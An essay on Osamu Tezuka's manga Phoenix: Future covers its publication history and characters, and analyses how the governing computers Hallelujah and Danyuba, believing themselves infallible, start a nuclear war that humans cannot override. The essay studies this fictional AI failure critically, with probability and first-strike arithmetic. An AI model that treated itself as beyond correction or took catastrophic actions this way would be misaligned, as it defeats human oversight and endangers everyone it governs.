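# Computers that govern and start a nuclear war in Tezuka's Phoenix: Future

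## Tezuka's Phoenix and the story of "Future"

*Phoenix* (in Japanese *Hi no Tori*, "firebird") is a manga series by the Japanese artist Osamu Tezuka, who worked on it on and off from 1954 until his death in 1989 and left it unfinished. It consists of twelve stories, each with its own plot and period. "Future" came out second, in instalments from December 1967 to September 1968. It takes place in the year 3404, when the Earth's surface is uninhabitable and the last humans live in five underground cities, each ruled by a central computer. A dispute between two of these computers leads to a nuclear war that destroys all five cities.

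### Osamu Tezuka

Outside Japan, Tezuka (1928–1989) is best known for *Astro Boy*, about a robot boy whose inventor builds him to replace a dead son and then discards him. Tanaka (2010), in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*, puts Tezuka's output at more than 700 manga and about 150,000 pages. Tezuka completed his medical training in 1951 and earned a doctorate in medicine ten years later, but chose to make his living from comics.

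The war shaped much of what Tezuka drew. In 1944 his school stopped teaching and he went to work at an army arsenal in Osaka. When his superiors caught him drawing comics, they punished him by sending him up the factory watchtower to look out for American bombers. He was on the tower during a raid when a bomb hit the roof two metres below him and killed the people who had taken shelter under the building. According to Tanaka, that day left him with a lasting mistrust of generals and politicians, and a fear of what people might do with scientific knowledge.

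Tezuka had been writing about nuclear war for sixteen years when he drew "Future". In *The Future World* (1951), two rival powers, the Star Nation and the Uranium Union, fight until almost nothing is left of either. Their leaders make peace too late to stop poisonous gas from spreading over the planet. Tezuka did not want to end the story with human extinction, so the gas turns into harmless oxygen at the last moment. In *Point X in the Pacific* (1953), a retired thief and his son destroy a new superbomb before the government that built it can test it. In both stories, human governments own the weapons and people decide what to do with them. In "Future", machines govern and the human race dies out.

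### How Phoenix fits together

Tezuka loved Stravinsky's ballet *The Firebird* and made two early attempts at a firebird story of his own, according to EBSCO's reference entry *Phoenix (manga)*. He began the first for a boys' magazine in 1954 but left it unfinished. The second, for a girls' magazine in 1956, was set in ancient Egypt, Greece and Rome and owed a good deal to Hollywood's costume epics. He later redrew the boys' version as "Dawn" for *COM*, a magazine he had founded for experimental comics. "Dawn" began the series now known as *Phoenix* in January 1967, and "Future" followed it directly in the same magazine.

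The stories alternate between past and future. According to Garrity (2013) in *House of 1000 Manga*, "Dawn" is set in the third century and "Future" in the thirty-fifth; "Yamato" in the fourth and "Space" in the twenty-sixth; and "Karma" in the eighth and "Resurrection" in the twenty-fifth. ("Yamato" refers to an ancient Japanese kingdom, not the underground city of the same name in "Future".) The gap between past and future keeps narrowing, though not quite steadily, until "Sun", the last story Tezuka finished, which runs one plot in the seventh century alongside another in the twenty-first.

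Badman's *The Structure of Tezuka's Phoenix* describes an early note by Tezuka, printed at the back of some of the English volumes, about ending the series in the present day, where the stories of the past and future would meet in one that pulled all the others together. Tezuka died before he could draw it, leaving only an outline for one more story, set in China in 1938. The plan explains why "Future" was the second story to appear but is the last chronologically. Tezuka began at the dawn of Japanese history, went straight to the far end of time, and set every later story between the two.

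"Future" may also come just before the first story, "Dawn". In its closing pages, a new human race has evolved and a man is hunting the firebird. "Future" doesn't name him, but Badman recognises him as Uraji, the hunter from the opening of "Dawn". Badman concludes that *Phoenix* never really goes back in time, and that each return to the "past" is a new cycle that follows another extinction. This is one reader's interpretation, reached on a rereading, and the chart of the series that Viz printed in its volumes shows a plain zigzag between past and future. Even so, the end of "Future" clearly loops back to the start of "Dawn".

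The firebird and a recurring cast also hold the series together. The bird's blood makes anyone who drinks it immortal, and greedy or frightened people hunt it in story after story. Tezuka often reused his characters in unrelated manga, as a film studio reuses its actors, and he called this his "star system". In *Phoenix* the practice takes on a religious meaning, because the same face in another century suggests the same soul born again. The clearest case is Saruta, a short man with an enormous head and a swollen, scarred nose. He is an officer in a queen's army in "Dawn" and a scientist in "Future", and Garrity observes that he is usually either committing a sin or atoning for one.

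### Editions and translations

English readers met the series in a different order. In the late 1970s a Tokyo group called Dadakai, whose members included Jared Cook, Shinji Sakamoto and Frederik L. Schodt, translated the first five volumes for Tezuka's production company. The company did nothing with the translation for nearly twenty-five years. When the American publisher Viz took it up in 2002, it began with the second story, "Future." Garrity calls this a test run, with Viz betting that the story would impress people enough to make them want the rest.

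The book appeared as *Phoenix: A Tale of the Future*, a large stand-alone volume of 296 pages. Green's *More Tezuka From Viz* (2002) reported that Viz planned to release it in May, but Anime News Network's release record for *Phoenix* lists 6 July. "Dawn" followed in 2003. Viz reissued "Future" in a smaller format in December 2004 as *Phoenix: Future* and completed the series in 2008. A digital edition of "Future" came out in 2014, but the printed books have long been out of print.

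Kodansha (2026) announced at Anime Expo in Los Angeles that it will publish a new edition in spring 2027. Penguin Random House's *Osamu Tezuka's Phoenix Series* lists the first volume, which contains "Dawn" and "Future", for 16 March 2027. The edition uses the Dadakai translation, which Schodt and Cook have helped to update. Its art comes from a restoration, published in Japan in 2020, that reproduces the pages as they first appeared in *COM*. Tezuka often revised his manga for later printings, so the new volume may differ in places from the English text that critics have quoted since 2002.

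The story is set in 3404, according to the page *Phoenix* on the official Tezuka website. Publishers Weekly's early review, *Phoenix*, mistakenly gives the year as 3034.

### The characters

Masato Yamanobe, the hero, is a young Class II Space Patrolman in Yamato. He lives with Tamami, a moopie who looks like a young woman.

A moopie is a shape-shifting alien that can give people vivid illusions, which is why the authorities have banned moopies and begun exterminating them. Crandol explains in the review *Phoenix* that moopies put people into a trance in which they see the Earth as it used to be, and that the experience is more addictive than any drug. Crandol describes Tamami as the last moopie left. Garrity adds that people raise moopies as ideal companions, and drily wonders how a society could do that and still forbid anyone to fall in love with one.

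Crandol reads the ban as a jab at the Japan of the 1950s and 1960s, which was torn between nostalgia and headlong modernisation. This reading fits Masato's superior, Rock Holmes, who is ambitious and ruthless and wants above all to stop human culture from sliding into decadence. He would see a population dreaming about vanished forests as decadent.

Dr. Saruta lives in a dome on the surface, where he tries to create artificial life. His only company is a robot, Robita. "Future" does not explain Robita's origin, but Tezuka did so a few years later in "Resurrection", which Badman summarises in *Phoenix Volume 5*. A man named Leon, whose brain is mostly artificial after an accident, falls in love with a robot, and a surgeon of sorts merges the two into a single machine. A manufacturer turns this machine into a product line, and children adore the Robitas for a human quality that other robots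 lack. When the authorities condemn a group of Robitas over a boy's death that they did not cause, the Robitas destroy themselves together. Saruta finds the only one left, alone on the Moon, and takes it with him. The robot in "Future" is therefore partly human, which complicates any reading of the story as a plain attack on machines.

### The plot in brief

A series of wars has driven humanity underground. In Yamato, Masato is hiding Tamami, and the two live as a couple. Rock finds out and orders Masato to kill her. Masato thinks seriously about obeying, then escapes with her to the surface, which is now a wasteland. (The new publisher's description promises a chase across the galaxy, but the other summaries keep the couple on Earth.)

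The phoenix guides them to Saruta's dome. Saruta is trying to bring back extinct animals, but the creatures he makes can live only inside the glass tubes where he grew them. He takes the couple in because he wants to revive the dying Earth and needs the phoenix and the help of his two guests, who are unwilling.

Meanwhile, the underground cities destroy one another in a nuclear war. Humanity and all other life on the planet die out.

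At this point the book is only about half over. The phoenix has made Masato immortal by having him drink its blood, and the rest of the book follows him, alone, through millions of years as life begins again from nothing. Thinking creatures eventually evolve, and human beings appear again at the very end.

### Love story or story about machines

The official Tezuka website does not mention that computers govern the cities in "Future". Its *Phoenix* page covers the search for Tamami, the flight to the dome and Saruta's research, and then adds that "the final war of the human race begins". Garrity's summary also leaves out the computers; civilisation simply collapses around the lovers. Viz Media's catalogue calls the book "above all" a great love story.

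Other accounts give the machines a prominent place. Penguin Random House describes a lone patrolman's love up against "a totalitarian, machine-run society". Publishers Weekly writes that "infallible computers" rule the five cities, and Crandol lists the drawbacks of government by machine among the ideas that even a child could take from the book. Badman goes further and argues that the computers dehumanise the people who let them take control. McDonald (2010) is less impressed, and the review *Osamu Tezuka's Phoenix* places supercomputers running city-states eighth in a list of ten familiar science-fiction ingredients in the story.

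How much importance accounts of Future give the computers depends more on which part of the book the reader has in mind than on how advanced real computers were at the time. Viz, for example, advertised the 2002 edition both as a love story and, in the announcement that Green quotes, as a parable about "the pitfalls of technology". The story follows Masato from beginning to end, and its whole second half has no cities and no computers to govern them, so a summary of what happens to Masato can leave the computers out. Such a summary cannot explain the war, though, because in the manga a quarrel between two machines causes it. Accounts that omit the computers either skip the war or give no reason for it.

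## How the computers govern the five cities

The quarrel between two computers can destroy humanity only because people have already let computers govern them. Each of the five cities is a separate state governed by its own computer, called an "electronic brain" in the 1960s manga. Hallelujah governs Yamato, where the story begins, and Danyuba governs Lengood, which becomes Yamato's enemy.

### What the computers control

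According to *Phoenix*, a summary on the website Yokoso Japan, an electronic brain manages the cities and people follow its commands. (The summary has one brain running all five cities, which can't be right, since the war starts between two of them.) Penguin Random House's word "totalitarian" implies a state that claims authority over private life as well as public affairs. The ban on moopies supports this description. As public policy, it decides the fate of a whole species. In private life, it determines whom people may live with and even what they may dream about. It also turns people into criminals, and the official Tezuka website says the authorities search for Masato because they suspect him of hiding Tamami.

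People enforce the computers' rule. Masato is one of them, a member of the Space Patrol under Rock's command, so his disobedience comes from inside the system. Yokoso Japan calls him an elite astronaut, while Garrity calls him a typical man of the thirty-fifth century. He is probably both, with a privileged post and ordinary opinions.

Badman writes that people let the computers take control, which makes "Future" a story about delegation. The survivors probably did so because wars had driven them underground, which gave them good reason to want a ruler without pride or a temper. Tezuka, who distrusted generals and politicians, would have understood the appeal.

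Tezuka may also have thought this hope was false. EBSCO finds the same view throughout *Phoenix*, that people stay greedy, selfish and warlike even as technologies and societies change. If so, putting a computer in charge of the state solves very little, because the officials below it are the same sort of people who fought the earlier wars.

Life in the cities also makes resistance harder. Garrity describes them as overcrowded and sealed indoors, with the inhabitants cut off from nature and from each other. People who barely know their neighbours can't easily discuss their doubts about an order.

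### The belief that the computers cannot be wrong

When Publishers Weekly calls the computers "infallible", it can only be describing their reputation, because three sentences later it reports that the cities blow each other up.

That reputation changes how people treat an order. People who think a ruler is usually right can still ask whether it is right this time, and can expect to hear reasons. But if they think it is never wrong, they take their own disagreement with an order as proof that they have made a mistake. Debate about policy then dies out even without a law against it, because no objection can succeed when everyone accepts that the ruler is never wrong.

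The citizens' belief that their computers are infallible has two weak points. First, a computer can reason perfectly and still reach a bad decision if it lacks the facts, and Hallelujah does not know that a banned moopie is living in Yamato with one of the city's own patrolmen. Second, there are five computers, and citizens can believe that all of them are infallible only until two of them disagree, as Hallelujah and Danyuba eventually do.

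### The order to kill Tamami

Masato's case shows how a decision passes through this system, and how much of it comes from people.

The authorities respond to the moopies' addictive visions with a general rule that every moopie must be killed, regardless of what it has done or whether anyone has come to harm. People have had to work hard to carry this out. According to a reader discussion, TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Phoenix (1954)*, moopies are so resistant to injury that Dr. Saruta studies them in the hope of creating an indestructible form of life.

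In Garrity's version, people raise moopies as companions but are forbidden to fall in love with them, so Masato's crime would be loving Tamami. In most other accounts, the authorities are exterminating the species. The official website says they suspect Masato of hiding Tamami, which makes sense only if her presence is itself illegal. Perhaps people kept moopies openly before the ban, which would reconcile the two versions.

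Rock then confirms the authorities' suspicion. Although the city computer is powerful, the case against Tamami depends on what Rock, a single official, learns about a subordinate's private life.

Masato is ordered to kill Tamami himself. The ban already requires her death, but the danger of addiction doesn't explain why Masato must be the one to kill her. Neither Crandol nor Publishers Weekly makes clear whether Hallelujah or Rock thought of this demand, but it looks like a human addition. It works as a test of loyalty, because Tamami has become as close to Masato as a wife, and killing her would prove that he puts the city first.

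Masato nearly passes the test, and his hesitation is perhaps the most disturbing moment in the affair. He has been breaking the ban for as long as he has lived with Tamami, but he could do that quietly, without deciding that the ban was wrong. A direct order forces him to choose, and refusing is not his first impulse. Fear of punishment and a lifetime of believing that the orders are always correct would each explain some of this.

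Masato finally flees with Tamami, the woman he loves, to an uninhabitable wasteland, so he must see no hope of changing the decision at home. His refusal to carry it out protects her for the moment but leaves the ban in place. He has no practical power to stop or reverse the decision, and Rock is free to come after them.

Tanaka compares two robot heroes of the 1950s, though without discussing "Future". Gigantor, from the manga by Mitsuteru Yokoyama, obeys whoever controls it, so it can change from hero to villain when someone else takes the controls. Astro Boy thinks for himself, and when other robots rebel against humans he often cannot work out whose side to take. In Yamato, the human patrolmen resemble Gigantor because they are as good or as bad as the orders they receive. Masato starts to behave like Astro Boy when he hesitates.

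### Rock Holmes

The system deals with Masato through Rock, an official who also has a crusade of his own against decadence. Penguin Random House describes him as willing to do anything to finish off the moopies, and he would presumably want them dead even if Hallelujah had never banned them.

Rock's reasons also differ from the official ones. The authorities object to moopies because of what the visions do to people, whereas Rock, according to TV Tropes, considers Tamami an animal. A government worried about addiction might try to keep people and moopies apart, or look for a cure. Someone who thinks of Tamami as an animal would hardly consider her death a loss, and would see Masato's attachment to her as one more symptom of decadence.

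Government by computer suits Rock. He remains ambitious under Hallelujah but no longer has to defend his ambition, since an order backed by a machine considered infallible needs no defence. A commentary on technology on the official Tezuka website's page *MESSAGE FOR EARTH* warns that people who gain power through technology tend to become arrogant and think themselves better than others merely because they are stronger. This warning fits Rock much better than it fits the computer. He is not deeply loyal to the system either, and once the war comes, he makes his own plans for restarting the human race.

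### Is the moopie ban about Japan?

Much supports Crandol's reading of the ban as a jab at post-war Japan's mixed feelings about modernisation. The moopies offer visions of a lost past, while the city that bans them is a huge modern metropolis to which Tezuka gave one of the oldest names for Japan. Tezuka also had personal reasons to care about a vanishing landscape. Tanaka recounts that when Tezuka was five, his family moved to Takarazuka, then a small town surrounded by rice fields, where he spent hours collecting insects and drawing them in detail.

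Other parts of the story fit less well. The inhabitants of Yamato mourn a world that bombs destroyed when war made the surface uninhabitable, whereas the Japanese of the 1960s were losing theirs to factories and new housing. Publishers Weekly attributes the extermination of the moopies to their power to induce "hallucinogenic fantasies" and does not mention the past, which makes the ban look more like a panic about drugs.

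Tezuka does not fully side with the dreamers either, since an addictive vision of a forest does not bring back any trees. But he evidently did not see moopies as a corrupting influence, at least later on. In "Nostalgia", which he drew between 1976 and 1978, a woman named Romy is failing in her attempt to populate a distant planet with her descendants. As Garrity recounts, the phoenix brings moopies to the planet, and a society of mixed human and moopie descent grows up there. A story from the late 1970s is not proof of what Tezuka meant in 1967, but it makes the extermination in "Future" look like a terrible waste.

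On balance, Crandol's reading explains the authorities better than it explains Masato. A government determined to keep people's minds on the present would have good reason to fear a creature that can show them the past. Masato breaks the law simply because he loves Tamami.

### Advice, decisions and the right to question

The citizens of Yamato rely on Hallelujah for advice, let it make their decisions, and have given up the right to question it. If Hallelujah only gave advice, it could warn people that moopies are addictive and let them decide what to do. If it also made the decisions, it could ban moopies, but people could still argue that the ban was a mistake and take back the power to repeal it. Once they also give up the right to question it, they stop considering that the ban could be a mistake, and nobody looks for a way to undo it.

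The plot suggests that Tezuka considered losing the ability to question the computers the most serious loss. People who can still ask whether the computer is right can challenge its bad decisions, which gives them some chance of recovering everything else. Masato has no special knowledge of policy and no authority to change it, and he differs from the people around him mainly because he finally refuses to obey. Yokoso Japan notes that the phoenix later entrusts him with the revival of the Earth. The task condemns him to millions of years alone, but it is also a kind of honour, given to the man who disobeyed. Badman's complaint that the computers dehumanise people supports this reading, since people who can no longer ask whether a decision is right have lost part of their own judgment as well as some power.

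Tezuka wrote about a related danger in "The Android: Astro Boy's Futurism", an essay for the magazine *Weekly Yomiuri*. The website *MESSAGE FOR EARTH* quotes a passage from it under the heading "My mother is a computer." Tezuka writes that as people use computers more, they are freed from production and intellectual work. Or perhaps the computers are really banishing them from it, and they are "becoming mere slaves of computers". In that case, he adds, robots may be the "people" of the future. The website gives no date for the essay, so it is unclear whether Tezuka wrote it before or after "Future".

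The essay and the manga describe slightly different kinds of servitude. In the essay, people lose their work and, with it, their freedom. In Yamato, Masato still goes on patrol and Rock still gives orders, but they no longer decide what the orders should be, which is the part of intellectual work that matters most in politics.

The commentary that accompanies the passage suggests how one loss might lead to the other, using the example of robots that bring up children. The robots would spare parents much trouble, but parents would also lose the important things they learn from their mistakes. Similarly, people learn to judge policies by making them and living with the results, so a city that leaves every hard decision to Hallelujah will have few people able to check its reasoning, even if somebody wants to.

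## How a dispute between two computers becomes a nuclear war

When Masato and Tamami leave Yamato, the city's police can no longer reach them. The official Tezuka website's *Phoenix* page describes them as fleeing their country, and a fugitive who crosses a border becomes a problem for other governments too. Their escape probably draws in Lengood, the city that Danyuba governs. Hallelujah and Danyuba reach opposite conclusions, neither gives way, and the quarrel ends in nuclear war.

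### The quarrel and the war

A 2018 review in Icelandic on the Goodreads page for *Phoenix, Volume 2* says the computers that have taken over as leaders go to war with each other because each is convinced of its own infallibility. The reviewer gives this explanation in half a sentence and mentions no disputed territory or old hatred between the two peoples.

The review also makes clear that the computers, as leaders, decide on war and wage it. Crandol likewise describes a government controlled "(literally)" by machines. Hallelujah and Danyuba never make peace, unlike the human leaders in Tezuka's *The Future World*, who did so too late to stop the gas.

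Accounts differ slightly on the timing. In Garrity's summary, the couple flee while civilisation is already collapsing around them. On the official website, the war begins underground while they are with Dr. Saruta, and *Tezuka Osamu's Circle of Life* (Godart, 2013) gives the same order of events. This order fits the plot better, because the couple are already outside the cities when the bombs go off.

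Godart adds that the snow of a nuclear winter already covers the surface when Masato and Tamami cross it, but Publishers Weekly places the nuclear winter after the computers' war. If Godart is right, people let computers decide when to use nuclear weapons even after seeing what those weapons do to a planet.

The destruction is abrupt. A Goodreads reader in 2022 found it "grim/nuts/funny" that the last five human colonies "just explode like that". Another reader complains of being given no reason to care about all the death, and wanted to see more of the cities first. The complaint is fair, though the abruptness suits a war that no citizen has debated.

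Godart recounts that after the great firebombing of Osaka in June 1945, Tezuka approached the Yodogawa River and saw a huge number of burned bodies floating in it. Tezuka later called it the greatest shock of his life and said that forty years of writing had not healed it.

It is less clear why all five cities perish when only two of them were in dispute. Yokoso Japan has all five enter a total war, and Godart has war erupt "between the remaining metropolises", which suggests that the other three joined in. Neither gives those three a motive, and the Icelandic reviewer mentions only two computers at war. The story apparently doesn't explain why the other three are destroyed. Tezuka had an obvious reason to destroy them, however, because Masato has to be alone on a dead planet in the second half of the book.

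### What Rock does

Godart counts four characters who outlive the cities: Masato, Tamami, Saruta and "one enemy of Masato", who must be Rock. Rock served Hallelujah as an enforcer and was supposed to protect the city. He had the rank to hunt down a moopie, but he could not prevent the war.

Rock responds to the catastrophe by deciding to leave the planet. A TV Tropes contributor describes him inviting Masato to go into space with him, and marvels that he expects a yes from a man he has been bossing around and who obviously dislikes him. Masato refuses, so Rock decides to take a girl instead.

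The girl is almost certainly Tamami, since two Goodreads reviewers complain that she is the only female character in the book. Rock thought of her as an animal and wanted her dead, but now his plan for restarting the human race depends on her. He dropped the city's policy on moopies as soon as there was no city left to enforce it, so it is hard to believe he ever supported it on principle.

### Why two infallible computers cannot settle a disagreement

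If the computers disagree about a question of fact, at least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A small calculation, which does not appear in the manga, illustrates how little a good record helps.

Suppose that each computer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. There are four possible results:

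| Hallelujah | Danyuba | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 |
| right | wrong | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |
| wrong | right | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the computers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The two middle rows cover those cases, and they are equally likely. When the computers disagree, the chance that Hallelujah is right is therefore 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099), or one half. A citizen of Yamato who trusted Hallelujah at odds of 99 to 1 now has no more reason to believe it than to believe the other computer.

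Better computers would not change this. If both computers are right with the same probability *r*, each middle row has probability *r*(1 − *r*), and the result is one half whatever *r* is. Greater accuracy only makes disagreements rarer. Even at 99% accuracy, two computers that answer a hundred separate questions have about an 86% chance of disagreeing at least once, and a government has to answer far more than a hundred questions.

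A machine that is certain it is right cannot make the correction from 99% to one half. Hallelujah assigns a probability of zero to the row in which it is wrong, and no evidence can raise that probability, so it has to conclude that Danyuba is wrong. Danyuba reasons the same way about Hallelujah. Their disagreement should make both less confident, but instead it convinces each that the other is defective.

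The computers can reach this deadlock without being completely certain. Suppose each expects to get one answer in 10,000 wrong and expects the other to get one in 100 wrong. After a disagreement, Hallelujah compares the probability that it is right and Danyuba is wrong (0.9999 × 0.01) with the probability of the reverse (0.0001 × 0.99). The first is 101 times the second, so Hallelujah is still 99% sure that it is right. By the same calculation, Danyuba is 99% sure that Hallelujah is wrong.

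The most obvious way out of such a deadlock is to ask the other three computers. If they are also right 99% of the time and make their errors independently, even a split vote can help. If two side with Hallelujah and one with Danyuba, all but one of the five votes cancel out, and the odds that Hallelujah is right go from even to 99 to 1. The vote would be much less informative if engineers had built all five machines alike or fed them the same reports, because the machines would then tend to make the same mistakes. But a computer that is already certain it is right has no reason to ask for a vote or accept the result.

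The computers could also compare their reasoning. Two machines with the same facts and assumptions will reach the same answer if neither makes a mistake, so they could go through the argument step by step to find where their reasoning differs. To do this, each would have to accept that its conclusion might be wrong. One Goodreads reader sees a parallel between the "mother computers" of "Future" and the oracle in "Dawn". The comparison is good because an oracle gives answers without reasons, so two oracles that contradict each other have no reasoning to compare.

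Comparing reasons would not help, though, if the computers had different goals. Hallelujah might correctly conclude that Yamato would be safer if Lengood helped it recover a pair of fugitives, and Danyuba might correctly conclude that Lengood would do better to refuse. Checking their reasoning would find no mistake in either. Governments usually deal with such conflicts by bargaining.

Bargaining is awkward for a ruler with a reputation for infallibility. If Hallelujah tells its citizens that a certain course is right and then settles for half of it, they may start to doubt its other orders. A human government can blame a compromise on circumstances and survive the embarrassment, but Hallelujah's authority depends on never having to make such excuses.

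### From disagreement to attack

Two governments can disagree about a fugitive for decades and do nothing worse than complain. An attack becomes attractive when each side also fears that the other will strike first.

A second calculation, which is likewise an illustration and not in the manga, shows how much fear this takes. Let peace be worth *W* to a city. Striking first is worth *s*, which is less than *W* because even a successful attack costs something. Being struck first is worth 0. Now suppose that a computer expects an attack with probability *p*. If it waits, it gets *W* with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*W* on average. If it strikes, it gets *s*. Striking looks better when *s* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as saying that

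*p* > 1 − *s*/*W*.

Let *W* be 100. If a first strike would leave the attacker's city badly damaged, with *s* = 20, the computer strikes only when it estimates that the chance of an attack is more than 80%. If the weapons would make victory easier, with *s* = 60, it strikes when the chance is more than 40%. The threshold is lower because the computer has more to gain by striking first, not because it is more hostile.

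A computer's certainty that it is right can now determine whether it attacks. Suppose Hallelujah thinks that a Danyuba in good working order would never attack, but that a defective one would do so half the time. If Hallelujah responds to the disagreement as it should, it gives Danyuba a one-half chance of being in error. Even if it assumes that any error means Danyuba is seriously defective, it puts the probability of an attack at one quarter, and with *s* = 60 it waits. If it is instead certain that it is right, the same assumption makes it certain that Danyuba is defective, so it raises its estimate to one half and attacks.

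A computer may also attack because it suspects that the other fears it. Suppose Hallelujah is sure a defective Danyuba would attack, but sees only a 30% chance that Danyuba is defective, which is below the 40% threshold for a strike. If Hallelujah also gives a working Danyuba a 20% chance of attacking out of fear of Hallelujah, the total danger becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%, and Hallelujah strikes. War can start this way even if neither computer wants it, because each has to guess what the other is guessing.

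The same arithmetic suggests one way the quarrel might have spread to the other three cities. A computer with a 40% threshold will not strike if it sees a 15% chance of attack from one neighbour. But if it has four such neighbours, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. A city with no part in the dispute could then decide to strike all of them. This would explain the total war in Yokoso Japan's account, but it is a guess, and Tezuka seems not to have cared about the question.

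In the story, striking first saves nobody, so *s* is 0 and the threshold becomes 1. No probability is greater than 1, so a computer would gain nothing by striking first, even if it knew for certain that an attack was coming. If Hallelujah and Danyuba had understood their position and wanted their cities to survive, neither would have started the war.

The computers may have misjudged the effects of their own weapons. Suppose a computer puts the chance of attack at one half and estimates *s* at 60. It compares 60 for striking with 50 for waiting, and strikes. If *s* is really 0, it gets 0 instead of the 50 it could expect from waiting. Its reasoning was valid, but its estimate of *s* was wrong. A ruler that admits it can be wrong might recheck such an estimate before acting, especially when earlier wars have already ruined the planet's surface.

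Or the computers may not have put survival first. Two rulers that fight because each is sure it is infallible may care more about being right than about the people they govern. A machine whose purpose is to make its orders prevail could count destroying a rival as a success even if its own citizens die. The numbers *W* and *s* would then measure success by the machine's standard, not the welfare of the city. The Icelandic reviewer's half-sentence doesn't rule this out.

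### Why nobody overrides the computers

To stop the war, somebody in Yamato would have to see that Hallelujah was wrong, be willing to disobey it, have the authority or physical means to stop it, and act in time. Any one of these conditions could fail, but the text gives much better evidence for some failures than for others.

Obedience is the explanation with the most support. If Masato can seriously consider killing Tamami on a superior's order, it is hard to imagine his colleagues mutinying over a foreign policy decision in which nobody they love is at stake.

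There is also good evidence that people lacked the authority to overrule Hallelujah. Rock should be the person in Yamato best able to take control of the city from the computer, but he ends up as a refugee.

The idea that people have lost the habit of judgment is more doubtful. It fits Badman's complaint about dehumanisation and may well be true of the crowd, but the two patrolmen the reader gets to know still judge for themselves, though they have little power. Masato eventually decides that an order is wrong and acts on his decision. Rock forms his own plans and changes them when it suits him.

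Lack of time is the explanation with the weakest support. The cities seem to explode suddenly, but an hour or a week can pass between two panels of a comic, so the scene is poor evidence that the warning was short. More time would also help only if somebody were ready to use it, and an extra day would not save a city where everyone was waiting for Hallelujah to tell them what to do.

The order to kill Tamami required a person to carry it out, so Masato could block it, at least for a while, by running away. Nobody has the same opportunity to stop a war that the computers wage themselves. If people did carry out any part of the attack, they obeyed their orders.

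Even a successful revolt in Yamato would have left Danyuba armed and certain that it was right. Yamato's new rulers would have faced the same choice as Hallelujah, to wait or to strike. Their one advantage would have been that they could doubt themselves and perhaps tell Lengood so. An override could have reliably prevented the war only if both cities had one and each knew that the other did.

### Are the computers just proud people?

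A sceptic could say that Tezuka gave two computers human pride, so the story teaches us about pride and has little to do with machines. Hallelujah and Danyuba fall out like two vain old kings, and no computer of 1967 could take offence. They also look dated, and one Goodreads reader compares them to the giant computers of the 1950s.

This is at least half right as an account of what Tezuka was doing. Godart argues that in *Phoenix* technology affects how people live but not the basic facts of human life and strife. Tezuka surely meant readers to recognise human rulers in the two computers, and some of the comedy people find in the ending depends on their doing so.

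But neither calculation depends on pride. They require a machine that assigns a probability of zero, or close to it, to its own errors and calculates that it can gain by attacking first. An engineer could build in the first condition without noticing, by designing a system that treats its past conclusions as settled facts. Two machines that met both conditions would reach the same deadlock even if they felt nothing.

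A computer with a fixed belief that it cannot be wrong would, in one respect, be more dangerous than a proud king. A king's pride comes and goes, and the thought of his own death may still frighten him, or someone he trusts may change his mind. The computer would judge everything it is told by its belief that it cannot be wrong, so even a warning that the war will kill everybody would not correct that belief.

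The objection does hold against the stronger claim that "Future" shows how computers in charge of weapons would really behave, because Tezuka invented Hallelujah and Danyuba and could make them as stubborn as he liked. Finding out how often real systems are this confident takes experiments, such as those that put AI models in charge of countries in simulated crises. The story describes one way government by machines could fail, and the arithmetic confirms that the failure does not depend on the machines having human feelings. One Goodreads reviewer takes the book's main lesson to be that there are no easy solutions, and replacing vain rulers with computers must have looked like an easy solution.

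## What happens after the war, and what the story blames

The nuclear war comes about halfway through "Future", and the rest of the book has no cities or computers. Garrity writes that Tezuka destroys all life on Earth "and it just keeps going". Life then starts again without Hallelujah or Danyuba, and the result is not much better, which matters to any argument about blame.

### Saruta's animals

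With almost everything dead, Saruta's laboratory looks like the only hope of restarting life. But Saruta has never found the secret of life, and the animals he makes survive only inside their glass tubes. Godart recounts that the phoenix came to Saruta before the war and told him that the Earth was sick, that his science could not heal it, and that someone else would come to save it.

Crandol writes in the review *Phoenix* that the animals raise interesting questions about the nature and value of life, but doesn't say which. One is whether Saruta has brought anything back. Wild animals find their own food and cope with the weather, while his depend on him and his equipment for everything and would presumably die soon after he did.

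The people of the five cities lived in much the same way. They could not survive on the surface either, and they depended on sealed cities, each run by a machine they did not control. When the machines failed them, they had no other way to survive. Masato and Tamami are alive only because they left, although Saruta's dome, where they now live, is also a sealed container.

Saruta's failure may also owe something to Tezuka's medical training. Godart writes that Tezuka, as a student doctor in Osaka, watched a patient die and saw a peaceful expression come over the face, "like a Buddha". Tezuka came to think that the life in one body might be a small part of some larger life force. For Godart, the episode also shows the limits of technology, since the hospital could not save the patient. Saruta is in the same position as those doctors because he cannot save the planet.

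### Masato alone

Tamami, Saruta and Rock all die. Masato can't, because the phoenix has had him drink its blood.

In other *Phoenix* stories, people kill for immortality, but Masato never sought it and tries to get rid of it. Badman's *Phoenix Volume 3* describes two scenes that a reader reminded him of. In one, Masato shoots himself in the head and then gets up again. In the other, he spends centuries visiting a capsule that holds a person in frozen sleep, and finally finds only dust inside. Badman calls both scenes harrowing and connects them to the role of suffering in Buddhism, where it is the first of the Four Noble Truths.

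The phoenix does not treat everyone this way. In "Resurrection" it warns Leon, the man who later becomes part of the robot Robita, not to drink its blood, and he burns the blood he has hidden. Leon asks what reason anyone would have to live after becoming immortal. Badman can't explain why the phoenix warns one man and has another drink, and suggests that it regards its blood sometimes as a gift and sometimes as a punishment. For Masato it seems to be both. The phoenix gives him a reason to live, watching over the Earth until life returns, but he has no say in the matter.

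Flickside's *The Manga That Changed Me* puts his wait at millions of years, while a TV Tropes contributor describes an immortal left alone for billions in the television version. Billions fits the plot better, because evolution on the real Earth took more than three billion years to get from the first cells to humans.

Masato's body eventually wears out, but his mind goes on. Godart quotes the manga's description of him as a "supra-living body" outside space and time, a being that does nothing but watch. The new species that evolve worship him as their Creator. According to TV Tropes, he becomes the god of this new world against his will.

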